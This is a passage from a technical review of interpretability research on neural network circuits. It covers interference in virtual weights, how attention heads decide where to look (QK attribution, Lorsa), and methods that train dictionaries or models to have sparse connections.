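The term with k = i and l = j is the intended connection, and all the others are interference. Suppose a layer has an intended connection of strength 2 from "France" to "Paris". If the direction for "Belgium" overlaps with "France" by 0.3, and the direction for "perfume" overlaps with "Paris" by 0.4, the layer also connects "Belgium" to "perfume" with a strength of 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.24. One such term is small, but a layer with thousands of intended connections adds thousands of terms to every virtual weight.

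### A toy model with a known circuit

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022, Transformer Circuits Thread) proposed that trained networks are in some sense noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones. If so, the virtual weights that researchers observe are distorted versions of the larger network's weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied this distortion by compressing networks whose correct weights they had chosen. They asked readers to treat all the results with low confidence.

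Their simplest model squeezes 100 features, each active 2% of the time, into 20 dimensions and tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The ideal circuit connects every feature to itself and to nothing else. The actual virtual weights, U = WᵀW, pass through only 20 dimensions, so they can't reproduce that pattern exactly. Most of the 9,900 entries that should be zero are nonzero.

Olah and colleagues proposed two definitions of interference. The ideal-weight definition compares the observed weight with the one the larger network would have, and counts the difference as interference. The loss definition removes one virtual weight at a time and measures

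ΔL(Uᵢⱼ) = loss without Uᵢⱼ − loss with Uᵢⱼ

The loss definition classifies a whole weight as real if removing it makes the loss rise, and as interference if the loss stays the same or falls. The ideal-weight definition can instead split a single weight into a real part and an interfering part.

In the toy model, a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the intended circuit. When the team trained a second model from a different random start, the real weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 2023 when they compared the logit weights of features from two one-layer language models, so those weights probably contained interference too.

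This first model is too easy in one respect, because its real weights stand out by their size. In the language model of 2023, the real and apparently meaningless weights of the base64 feature overlapped. To reproduce that, the team compressed a more complicated network,

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

with 128 features, into 16 dimensions. The matrix A links features only within eight separate blocks, and within a block only a tenth of the possible links exist. That makes about 205 intended connections among 16,384 virtual weights. Here real and interference weights do overlap in size. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, point out that no cut-off on size can then separate them.

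Remeasuring the loss after removing each weight takes too much compute in a large model, so Olah and colleagues tested scores that need less: the size of the weight, ERA, TWERA, and how often the two features are active together. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The scores looked much more promising when the team measured how much of the total effect on the loss the scores captured, rather than how many of the real weights they found.

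Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that weights can interact, so testing them one at a time doesn't show the effect of removing many together. They rebuilt the 128-feature model, though they had to keep the compressing matrix fixed during training to get the same behaviour. They then learned a ranking of the weights by gradient descent. At each training step, their method picks a random number of weights to keep and adjusts the ranking so that the kept weights give a low loss. Pruning by this ranking eventually produced a lower loss than the complete model had, which means that some of the interference in the toy model is harmful and not just useless.

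### Where the definitions disagree

So far the examples have treated overlap between directions as an accident that a model would be better off without. With correlated features, it can be useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of which words occur in passages from Wikipedia and then recover the lists. The recovered value of word i is

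f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is the word's direction and the sum runs over all other words. The direction for "December" overlapped with the one for "Christmas", so the presence of "December" helped the network recover "Christmas". This kind of arrangement was more common when the network had few dimensions, or when training penalised large weights.

In a circuit that is only supposed to copy each word, a link from "December" to "Christmas" is interference by the ideal-weight definition. But removing the link makes the predictions worse, so it is real by the loss definition. The loss definition seems better suited to explaining behaviour, because it identifies what the network uses. However, its answer depends on the text, so a weight that does nothing on the training data could matter on unusual inputs.

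Features that are never active together cause a different problem. Olah and colleagues trained a toy model on two sets of 100 features, where only one set could be active at a time. Weights between the two sets varied more than weights within a set, and some were very large and negative. This is probably because these weights don't increase the loss when the features they connect are never active together. Removing each weight and measuring the loss can distinguish these accidental weights from real inhibition, which co-activation scores can't do.

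The formula for weight superposition may also be too simple, because it assumes that the contributions of different connections add up, which Olah and colleagues came to doubt. Suppose a model stores two features as +1 and −1 along a single dimension and has to double both. Adding the two contributions gives a weight of 2 × 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) × (−1) = 4, but the features share the weight, so a weight of 2 doubles both. Any method that tries to recover the intended connections by undoing a sum would get this case wrong.

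Olah and colleagues thought it quite likely that researchers could ignore interference weights when studying alignment, but were not fully convinced. One hypothesis is that these weights help cause adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. If so, a diagram that left out the weights could describe normal behaviour well but miss what an attacker could exploit.

### A language model as 331 million connections

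In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same phenomenon in a model trained on real text and code. Their transformer has about 2.9 million parameters, with one attention layer of four heads, one MLP layer of 1,024 neurons, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They left out layer normalisation so that every route through the model would be an exact product of matrices.

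They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, then multiplied out all the routes between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The model can read 1,024 positions, so together with the vocabulary there are 5,120 possible sources at the input. The virtual weights fall into six families:

| From | To | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Current token or position | Output token | 21.0 million |
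| Current token or position | Transcoder feature | 21.0 million |
| Transcoder feature | Output token | 16.8 million |
| Attended token or position, through a head's OV circuit | Output token | 83.9 million |
| Attended token or position, through a head's OV circuit | Transcoder feature | 83.9 million |
| Current token or position, through a head's QK circuit | Attended token or position | 104.9 million |

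The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. The expanded model computes its own attention patterns, so it reproduces the original on any input. But it still needs a correction for the transcoder's errors, which none of the virtual weights explain.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues gave each virtual weight two scores. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

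effectiveness = ½ E[Varₚ(a)]

Here a is the list of changes that the weight makes to the logits, p is the model's output probabilities, and Varₚ is the variance of those changes when each token counts in proportion to its probability. E is an average over about 537 million tokens of text. This approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the predictions with and without the weight. If a weight w leads directly to output token j, and its source has activation s, the formula becomes

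effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it promotes a token that other parts of the model have already made very unlikely. With s = 1, a weight of 2 to a token with 0.01% probability scores 0.0002, while a weight of 0.5 to a token with 50% probability scores 0.031, about 150 times as much.

For each weight leading into a transcoder feature, the team calculated how the feature's activation would change without the weight, including whether it would cross its threshold. Unlike ERA and TWERA, this calculation accounts for inhibition. If a negative weight keeps a feature at zero when its activation would otherwise be 4, the weight's effect is −4.

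Helpfulness is the loss definition of the toy study, averaged over real text. For a weight to output token j, removing it changes the loss on one token by

log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e⁻ˢʷ)) + sw · 1(j is the correct token)

and a positive average means that the weight helps. Suppose sw is 2 and the model gives token j a probability of 1%. When j is wrong, removing the weight improves the loss by about 0.009. When j is right, removing it makes the loss worse by about 1.99. The weight is worth having if j is correct more than about once in 230 times. Since the same weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, the team needed a billion tokens to estimate the average for each weight they sampled.

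### "IN" and "utions"

The team's main example is a prompt that ends in the middle of the word ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter. The last token is "IN" and the model correctly predicts "E", although none of the main routes through the model ranks "E" first. The direct route from the current token and its position ranks "Mrs" first, the attention route ranks "ely" first, and the MLP route ranks "ATION" first. All three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total when the model adds the scores together.

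The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The second term in the formula for helpfulness is therefore always zero and the first is always negative, so whenever this weight changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible continuations in capitals.

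This weight is better evidence for interference than the strange connections in larger models because it connects two ordinary tokens. It doesn't depend on a transcoder, so a badly chosen or badly labelled feature can't explain it. There would also be no reason for the weight to be large if training could have set it independently of the others.

Large virtual weights aren't always misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights are very helpful, promoting fragments of Chinese characters and suppressing pieces of European words. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights are to Arabic script. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, but harmful weights remain mixed in with helpful ones.

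A feature for newlines in computer code shows how hard it can be to read a circuit from raw weights, even when every input is known. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but position also affects the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant value. The newline token has only a weak positive weight, while other whitespace tokens have strongly negative ones. These negative weights are the important part of the circuit, because attention provides similar input for newlines and other whitespace, and the weights prevent the feature from responding to the other whitespace. Ranking by effectiveness put these weights at the top, but Turner and colleagues still had to examine activations on text to work out how they fitted together.

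### How many connections can go?

Across the whole model, the least effective weights make almost no difference to the loss, those in the middle are a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective are nearly all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one in the team's sample.

The team removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, which means the model gave the correct token about 1% less probability on average. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats, or about 7% less probability. For comparison, the full model improves on random guessing by 4.94 nats. Pruning by size alone performed far worse. Keeping only 1% of the virtual weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, badly hurt performance.

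To find out whether a better score would allow more pruning, they estimated helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 weights. Of these, 47.6% were helpful on average and 12.7% had no effect. The helpful weights were also stronger, with a combined effect about 13 times that of the harmful ones. Most of the help comes from a small fraction of them, so one can set a less strict target and try to preserve only most of the total helpfulness. The share of weights required then depends heavily on the target:

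| What to preserve | Share of weights kept | Number kept |
|---|---|---|
| All weights that help on average | 47.6% | 158 million |
| Loss within 0.01 nats of the full model | 30% | 99 million |
| Loss within 0.1 nats of the full model | 15% | 50 million |
| 99% of total helpfulness | 13.6% | 45 million |
| 90% of total helpfulness | 2.43% | 8 million |

Four of these five targets leave tens of millions of connections, for a model with fewer than 3 million parameters. Multiplying out the routes made the model more than 100 times larger, so discarding 85% of the connections still leaves it about 17 times its original size. The other target, preserving 90% of the total helpfulness, would leave less than three times as many connections as the original has parameters. If nearly all of them were easy to interpret, the increase in size might be worthwhile.

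The two figures for total helpfulness are only estimates, because the team measured the effect of removing each weight alone. Two weights that cancel each other out can both look important, since removing one leaves the other's effect in place, even if removing both would change little, while weights that do the same job can all look dispensable. The estimates therefore don't show how well a model with only 2.43% of the weights would perform.

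### The case for a better basis

Turner and colleagues conclude that researchers need to identify interference to read global circuits, but that doing so is not enough. The second point follows fairly directly from the numbers, since even a perfect filter for useless weights would leave about half of all weights in place.

They suspect that the problem is the basis, the set of units they drew connections between. The same computation can need many connections in one basis and few in another. Suppose 500 tokens can end a word, and each raises the probability of the same 1,000 tokens that can begin one. Connecting these tokens directly takes 500,000 connections, and no filter should remove any of them, because all are helpful. With one unit for "a word has just ended" and another for "a word begins here", the same rule takes 500 connections into the first unit, one between the two, and 1,000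 out of the second, for a total of 1,501.

The team did not find such a basis for their model, so its existence remains a conjecture. The obvious places to look are the transcoder's features, several of which are polysemantic, and the four attention heads, which probably are too. Grouping tokens by language or part of speech might also simplify the connections. But much of what a one-layer model learns is which token tends to follow which, and some of these facts, such as "IN" being followed by "T" more often than by "E", may have no short summary and might just have to be listed. The units also need to be understandable as well as few, since the original matrices already describe the model compactly but nobody can read them.

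Turner and colleagues also suspect that no other way of scoring individual weights would allow much more pruning. The ranking that Arora, Acharya and colleagues learned in the toy model gives some reason to doubt this, because it accounts for weights that are removed together. But the toy model's circuit was sparse by design, with only about 1% of the possible connections, and the language model's circuit may not be. Other researchers either try to get a sparser set of connections by changing how they train the model or its transcoders, or look for components in the weights themselves.

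The two scores could still be useful for comparing bases. In a good basis, the vast majority of connections would be ineffective or harmful, and the few that remained would account for nearly all of the model's performance. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey writes that over the past year Anthropic's team has moved substantially away from its long-term agenda of fully decomposing models, towards research that could help with safety within 18 months.

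### What one layer leaves open

The model has only one MLP, so none of the six families connects one MLP feature to another. Such connections make up most of a global account of a deep model, and they are the ones that looked so strange in *Circuit Tracing*. Both ends are learned features, so if a connection looks odd, the weight may be interference or one of the features may be misunderstood.

The proportions in the tiny model may not carry over to larger models either. Each accidental overlap is smaller in a wider model, because two random directions typically have an inner product of about 0.06 in magnitude in a residual stream of 256 dimensions and about 0.016 in one of 4,096. But a larger model also represents many more features, in many layers that share the same stream, so far more overlaps add up. Later layers might cancel or amplify some of the errors from earlier ones. The tiny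 model's loss was also still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have weakened some of its harmful weights.

Researchers can't yet measure the answer directly, because the features of a large model form far too many pairs to test one at a time. They will have to rely on scores that take less compute, such as ERA and TWERA. Turner and colleagues found that a modified version of ERA gives results quite similar to effectiveness in their model. It is unknown whether this also holds across many layers, and checking even a small sample of connections would require removing each one from a large model and running the model on a lot of text.

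## Explaining where attention looks (2025–2026)

Turner and colleagues' expanded model computes its own attention patterns, but attribution graphs for deeper models treat those patterns as fixed. The graphs therefore show what attention heads carry from one token to another, but not why a head attends to one token rather than another. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out the same gap in feature circuits from several other groups.

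### "Aunt Sally" and 1945

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge in *Circuit Tracing* that in many cases this gap makes their graphs "essentially useless". For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In the graph, edges run straight from features on the first "Sally" to the output "Sally". This shows that the model repeated an earlier name, but not how it found the right word to repeat.

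Researchers had already explained this behaviour, called induction, in two-layer models without MLPs. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies that token. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could seem like a step backwards.

In their other example, the model has to choose the year in which World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer, "B", to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The team searched manually and found three features that are active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. The team guessed that the model attends to whichever option activates them, but could not test this with the graph.

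### A term for every pair of features

To decide where to look, a head first calculates a score for each position it could attend to. Let x be the residual vector at the current token (the query side) and y the vector at a candidate position (the key side). Leaving out a constant factor, the score is

s = xᵀMy

where M is the product of the head's query and key matrices. This is a bilinear form, which means that the score is linear in each vector if the other stays fixed. If a dictionary rebuilds x as Σ aᵢdᵢ and y as Σ bⱼdⱼ, the score becomes

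s = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (dᵢᵀMdⱼ)

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each term belongs to one pair of features. The part in brackets depends only on weights, while the activations aᵢ and bⱼ depend on the prompt. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call this breakdown QK attribution. Ge and colleagues had already interpreted the QK circuits of important heads in 2024, but only after they had found a circuit by other means.

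Suppose the current token has a feature for titles with an activation of 2, and the candidate position has a feature for first names with an activation of 3. If the weight between them is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. With 200 active features at each position, one head has 40,000 of these terms for each pair of positions. A prompt of 20 tokens has 210 pairs of positions, since each token can attend to itself or any earlier token, so a single head has 8.4 million terms. Doubling the number of active features at each position would quadruple that. To keep the analysis manageable, Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the largest.

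A high score doesn't guarantee a position much attention, because the softmax weighs it against the scores of the other positions. A position with a score of 4.8 gets 98% of the attention if the only other position scores 1, but 4% if the other scores 8. Liu and Deng, who calculate the scores between all pairs of SAE features from a head's weights, make the same point. A term that adds the same amount to every position's score, however large, has no effect on where the head attends.

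### Chains of heads

QK attribution explains one head at a time, so it is useful only if one knows which heads produced an edge in the graph. With transcoders, that is hard to find out because at every attention layer between two features, the signal can stay in the residual stream or pass through any one of the heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, there are 13 routes through one layer, 2,197 through three and about 138 billion through ten. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

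Chains of heads are also a main obstacle to prompt-independent weights. Each chain has a fixed virtual weight, calculated by multiplying the OV matrices of its heads. But two features ten layers apart have 138 billion of these weights between them, and the model scales each one by the attention at every step of its chain. *Circuit Tracing* considers calculating a weight for each individual head, but notes that this would miss the chains and still require an explanation of where each head attends.

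Kamath and colleagues avoided chains by using SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. The contribution of head h to an edge from feature s to feature t is then

aₛaₜ (dₜᵀWₕdₛ) × αₕ

where Wₕ is the head's OV matrix and αₕ is its attention from t's position to s's. They call this the head loading. They had also tried combining transcoders with dictionaries for the attention layers, but the errors accumulated until error nodes dominated the graphs. Their choice has a cost, because links between SAE features through an MLP can change with the prompt, which transcoders had avoided.

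### What the method explained

For "Aunt Sally", the team found two groups of heads. At the first "Sally", one group attends to the previous word because query-side features for first names interact with key-side features for titles. These heads copy the information that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the other group attends to names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular, including "Sally".

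The researchers then removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from "Sally", but only in the input to the second group's QK circuits. The model stopped copying and suggested common names for aunts. To get this effect, they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the heads they considered, but on fewer than half as many if they froze the other heads' attention patterns. They suspect that later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. If so, removing one head at a time would make each look unimportant.

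In the multiple-choice example, the heads tend to attend to features for correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Weakening these features on option B and adding them to A or C changed the model's answer, which supports the earlier guess. It remains unclear how the model marks 1945 as correct, because error nodes hide what input the relevant features receive from the question.

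The best argument for the method is a case that the features alone explain almost nothing about. Haiku says "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features that lead to the answer get their input from "banana", mostly from generic features for nouns. But different heads attend to "banana" in each case. What the team calls concordance heads attend to it when the colour fits, and discordance heads attend to it when the colour doesn't fit. Replacing "yellow" with "red" on the query side of these heads was enough to change the answer to "No". The same heads respond to whether 18 + 5 = 23 is correct. The team had expected the model to work out the right answer and compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence that it did.

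For the French sentence that asks for the opposite of "petit", the graph had shown features for smallness leading to features for largeness but had not explained the reversal. Weakening features for "opposite" on the query side of the responsible heads made the model offer synonyms such as "faible". Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, studied a similar English sentence in GPT-2. Accounting for 80% of the connection from "large" to "small" took more than 40 heads in the original model, but only five in a version they had trained to attend to very few tokens. They say their result agrees with that of Kamath and colleagues, but the agreement is loose because the features for "opposite" in GPT-2 acted mainly on the key side.

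QK attribution gives the terms for every position, including negative ones, but someone still has to search them by hand to find what kept a head from attending to other positions. The case studies also don't account for word order. If a text mentions several people with titles, the heads at "Sally" need to attend to the title right before the name, and the feature pairs in these studies don't explain how they do that.

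### The same heads on other text

Kamath and colleagues named heads after their role on one prompt and warned that the names might not fit elsewhere. Anthropic built a tool to study heads on ordinary text, and in *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used it to revisit the head behind the multiple-choice answer. None of the texts that activated the head most contained multiple-choice questions. The head seems to help the model repeat earlier content. On the key side, it responds to features that mark something as relevant, and on the query side, to features that indicate the model is about to mention it.

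The features differ completely between a quiz, a dialogue and a sentiment classification task, and they are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. But the head's key matrix maps them to similar directions. This is encouraging for a global account, because one rule might replace a long list of feature pairs. The team's best guess is that the head does only one thing, but they don't yet have a description precise enough to test.

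Another head has at least three unrelated functions, one of which involves years. The model splits 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. QK attributions on individual examples suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the team varied only the year in a prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither the attributions nor the attention patterns had indicated this limit.

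A third head seems to detect places that don't belong together. It was tested on 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to a country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. In ordinary text, though, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied features for Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced attention to the "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. This behaviour can't be understood from the tokens or the later head alone.

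### One behaviour in several heads

Even a single head may be the wrong unit to study. Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a model spreads one behaviour over several heads, as Anthropic's toy models did in 2023. Suppose two heads each write 0.5 along some direction when pattern P occurs, and a later feature needs an input of at least 0.8. If the first head also writes 0.5 for pattern Q, and the second for pattern R, the later feature still responds only to P. Anyone who studied the heads separately would see a confusing mixture of P and Q in the first and of P and R in the second.

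In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for this in an 18-layer model using multi-token transcoders. Each transcoder feature reads from one token and writes to others, using a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When the researchers restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error. The restricted features also attended between seemingly unrelated tokens more often.

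Behaviours may also be spread across layers. An SAE trained jointly on the heads of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same combined error.

The notes call this significant evidence, but it is indirect. A feature that can combine heads will also have an advantage if several heads do the same job, as in the "Aunt Sally" example, even though each head is understandable by itself. Luger and colleagues suspect that attention superposition exists, but wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example in a real language model. They also point out that a head can have several jobs without superposition, because it can write the result of each job in a different direction. A neuron writes along only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart.

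### Replacing the attention layer

Transcoders made MLPs easier to analyse by replacing them, so several groups have tried to do the same for attention. Jermyn and colleagues first trained a layer with many simple heads to imitate the original attention layer. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the team could not overcome difficulties in training. Their multi-token transcoders worked better, but these reuse the original attention patterns and so can't explain them.

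The same notes describe an attempt to avoid the quadratic growth in feature pairs. In "QK diagonalization", each query feature interacts only with the key feature of the same number, so 200 features on each side give 200 terms instead of 40,000. With features that each read a single direction, the team struggled to bring the normalised error in the attention patterns below about 0.25 without using too many features at once. Nearly all of the accuracy came from about a thousand induction features, and adding more features did not help. The team suspected that one direction per feature was not enough and moved on to features that read several.

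The OpenMOSS group at Fudan University trained a complete substitute. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call it low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. Each Lorsa head reads one direction v and writes one direction w. At position i it computes

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (v·xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the residual vector at position j and Aᵢⱼ is the head's attention from i to j. It then adds zᵢw to the output. Only the heads with the largest z at each position contribute. Unlike a multi-token transcoder, Lorsa learns its own QK circuits:

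| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

In 24 automated comparisons on Pythia, Lorsa heads were easier to interpret than SAE features in six cases and harder in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. When Llama calculates 36 + 62, three Lorsa heads bring in the number 36. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. Three more heads do the same for 62.

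He and colleagues also report that about a quarter of their Lorsa heads correspond to several original heads. Some of these cases may reflect duplicate original heads rather than superposition. For instance, a Lorsa head that predicts repetitions of "you" draws almost equally on two original heads, both of which perform induction.

OpenMOSS released Lorsa layers for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters in April 2026, according to Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* combines these layers with transcoders in what the group calls complete replacement models. Each Lorsa head has its own node in the resulting graphs, and selecting it shows which features, and which pairs of features, made it attend from one position to another. The graphs therefore include the previously missing explanation of where attention looks. However, errors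 from the attention replacements may add to those from the transcoders, as they did when Kamath and colleagues tried similar combinations.

Lorsa has other weaknesses. Most of its heads are never active. Dozens of heads share each QK circuit, so it is uncertain whether one can understand each head independently. In early attempts, He and colleagues failed to find Lorsa heads that prepare information for the QK circuits of later heads, as happens in the "Aunt Sally" example.

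Luger and colleagues object more generally to all methods whose units each write a single direction. Copying a word requires many directions, so these methods have to split induction into many pieces. The published examples of Lorsa heads fit this description, with separate induction heads for last names, for abbreviations, for Italian and for words after "and" or "with". The QK circuits still have as many dimensions as the originals and are just as hard to read. Making them one-dimensional too may not work, because Luger and colleagues doubt that a sum of such simple heads could approximate every real head.

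## Training for fewer connections (2025–2026)

Nearly all the methods described so far learn features first and then find connections between them. As a result, each active feature usually depends slightly on many earlier ones. Suppose a feature receives 0.5 from each of two earlier features and 0.01 from each of 200 others. The weak connections together supply two thirds of the input, so an explanation that includes only the two strong ones leaves out most of it. Since 2025, researchers have tried to make these interactions sparse, as Bricken and colleagues had suggested, by changing how they train either the dictionaries or the language model itself.

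### Penalising the Jacobian

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained two SAEs together, one on an MLP's input x and one on its output y. If sⱼ is the activation of input feature j and tᵢ that of output feature i, the Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives

Jᵢⱼ = ∂tᵢ/∂sⱼ

Each entry measures how much the output feature changes when the input feature gets slightly stronger. Training minimises

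‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

where k is the number of features that each SAE allows to be active at once, 32 in these experiments.

With 32,000 features on each side and a batch of 1,000 tokens, the Jacobians have about a trillion entries. But only entries between active features matter, which leaves 32 × 32 = 1,024 per token. Farnik and colleagues derived an efficient formula for these by hand. On the smallest model, training a pair of SAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for a single ordinary SAE, so the penalty added little time beyond that needed to train the second SAE.

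The team tested Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, one MLP at a time. A moderate penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries, while reconstruction became only slightly worse and automated interpretability scores hardly changed. Stronger penalties damaged reconstruction, almost entirely in the output SAE. Most of the remaining entries were close to zero but not exactly zero, so anyone drawing a circuit would still have to choose a cut-off.

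The Jacobians were also much sparser in trained models than in copies with random weights, and the penalty made a bigger difference in the trained ones. This comparison is a useful control because earlier work had found that ordinary SAEs get similar interpretability scores on random and trained models.

A derivative describes only small changes, so Farnik and colleagues tested larger ones. They lowered one input feature's activation by 1 (the median activation was 2.5) on one token and held the other features fixed. For 97.7% of feature pairs, the derivative predicted the effect almost exactly. The penalty favours few strong connections on each token, but these connections can differ between tokens.

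The method covers a single MLP, so it did not produce a circuit through the model. The team inspected the feature pairs with the largest entries and found them generally interpretable, but considered the problem of interpreting them properly "very subtle and complex".

### Masking virtual weights

A stricter approach fixes the set of connections for all prompts. jacobcd52, in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, an early-stage project from 2025, combined a CLT with SAEs for the attention outputs and gave every virtual weight Vᵢⱼ a switch mᵢⱼ, which is either 0 or 1. Leaving out biases and attention, a feature's activation is then

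fᵢ = σ(Σ mᵢⱼ Vᵢⱼ fⱼ)

where σ is the activation function and the sum runs over earlier features. Training learns the switches along with the dictionaries and penalises every connection that stays on.

The loss also includes reconstruction error and the difference from a second, ordinary run, in which each feature is computed from the language model's real activations. Without this last term, the sparse network might reproduce the model's activations using quite different features and steps.

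Masks should handle inhibition better than co-activation scores such as TWERA. Removing a negative weight that keeps a feature off would switch the feature on and make the reconstruction worse, so the reconstruction loss favors keeping the connection.

The experiments used Pythia-70m, which has six layers, with 4,096 features in each dictionary. In the version that jacobcd52 examined most closely, a typical live feature had about 100 incoming connections. Reconstruction improved as the number of connections rose, but it was poor even with every connection on, partly because errors accumulated from layer to layer. Many features also never became active. Ordinary dictionaries trained the same way had a similar problem, so the masks were probably not the only cause.

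Some of the connections made sense. One layer-2 feature responds to biographies, especially passages about education. Its strongest inputs come from similar features, which take input from features for words like "university" and "faculty" and for the openings of encyclopedia-style descriptions. Another feature responds to capitalised words after "of", but it has 169 inputs, most of which seem to detect "of" in different contexts. A single feature for "of" might have replaced most of them. The dictionary had split the concept into too many features, and the penalty on connections did not merge them.

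The masked network also has two inputs that are not sparse. It uses the original model's attention patterns, and every feature can read directly from the residual stream at the start of the first layer. The memory needed for the masks grows with the square of both the dictionary size and the number of layers. jacobcd52 expected clear benefits only with fewer than about 20 connections per feature, and doubted that the masked network's connections gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries, but had not compared the two.

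### A language model made mostly of zeros

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI avoided dictionaries in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by training language models with sparse connections. They used the ordinary next-token loss and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. Over the first half of training, they usually reduced the number of entries they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

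A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels (single coordinates of the residual stream). This discourages the model from spreading a concept over many channels. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao notes that treating neurons and channels as the features guarantees that their interactions are sparse and free of interference weights.

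Most of the models have eight layers and 2,048 channels, and all were trained on Python code. The team wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible completions, and searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each one. They removed neurons, attention channels and individual reads from or writes to the residual stream by replacing each one's activation with its average. They removed the same parts for every prompt and token position, so each remaining circuit describes a whole task rather than one prompt. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code.

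One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening quote. Another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening quote.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the last token, where it determines the closing quote.

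This circuit explains why the head attends where it does, which an ordinary attribution graph does not. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which are in the circuit. Gao and colleagues were therefore optimistic that someone could have found the circuit from the weights alone, without first choosing a task.

The team used a second circuit to test their understanding on new inputs. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. Two brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. The team correctly predicted that the model would close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, even with nothing removed from the model. Dense models of similar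 ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is better evidence that the team understood the circuit than the circuit's size is, because they had not used long lists to find it.

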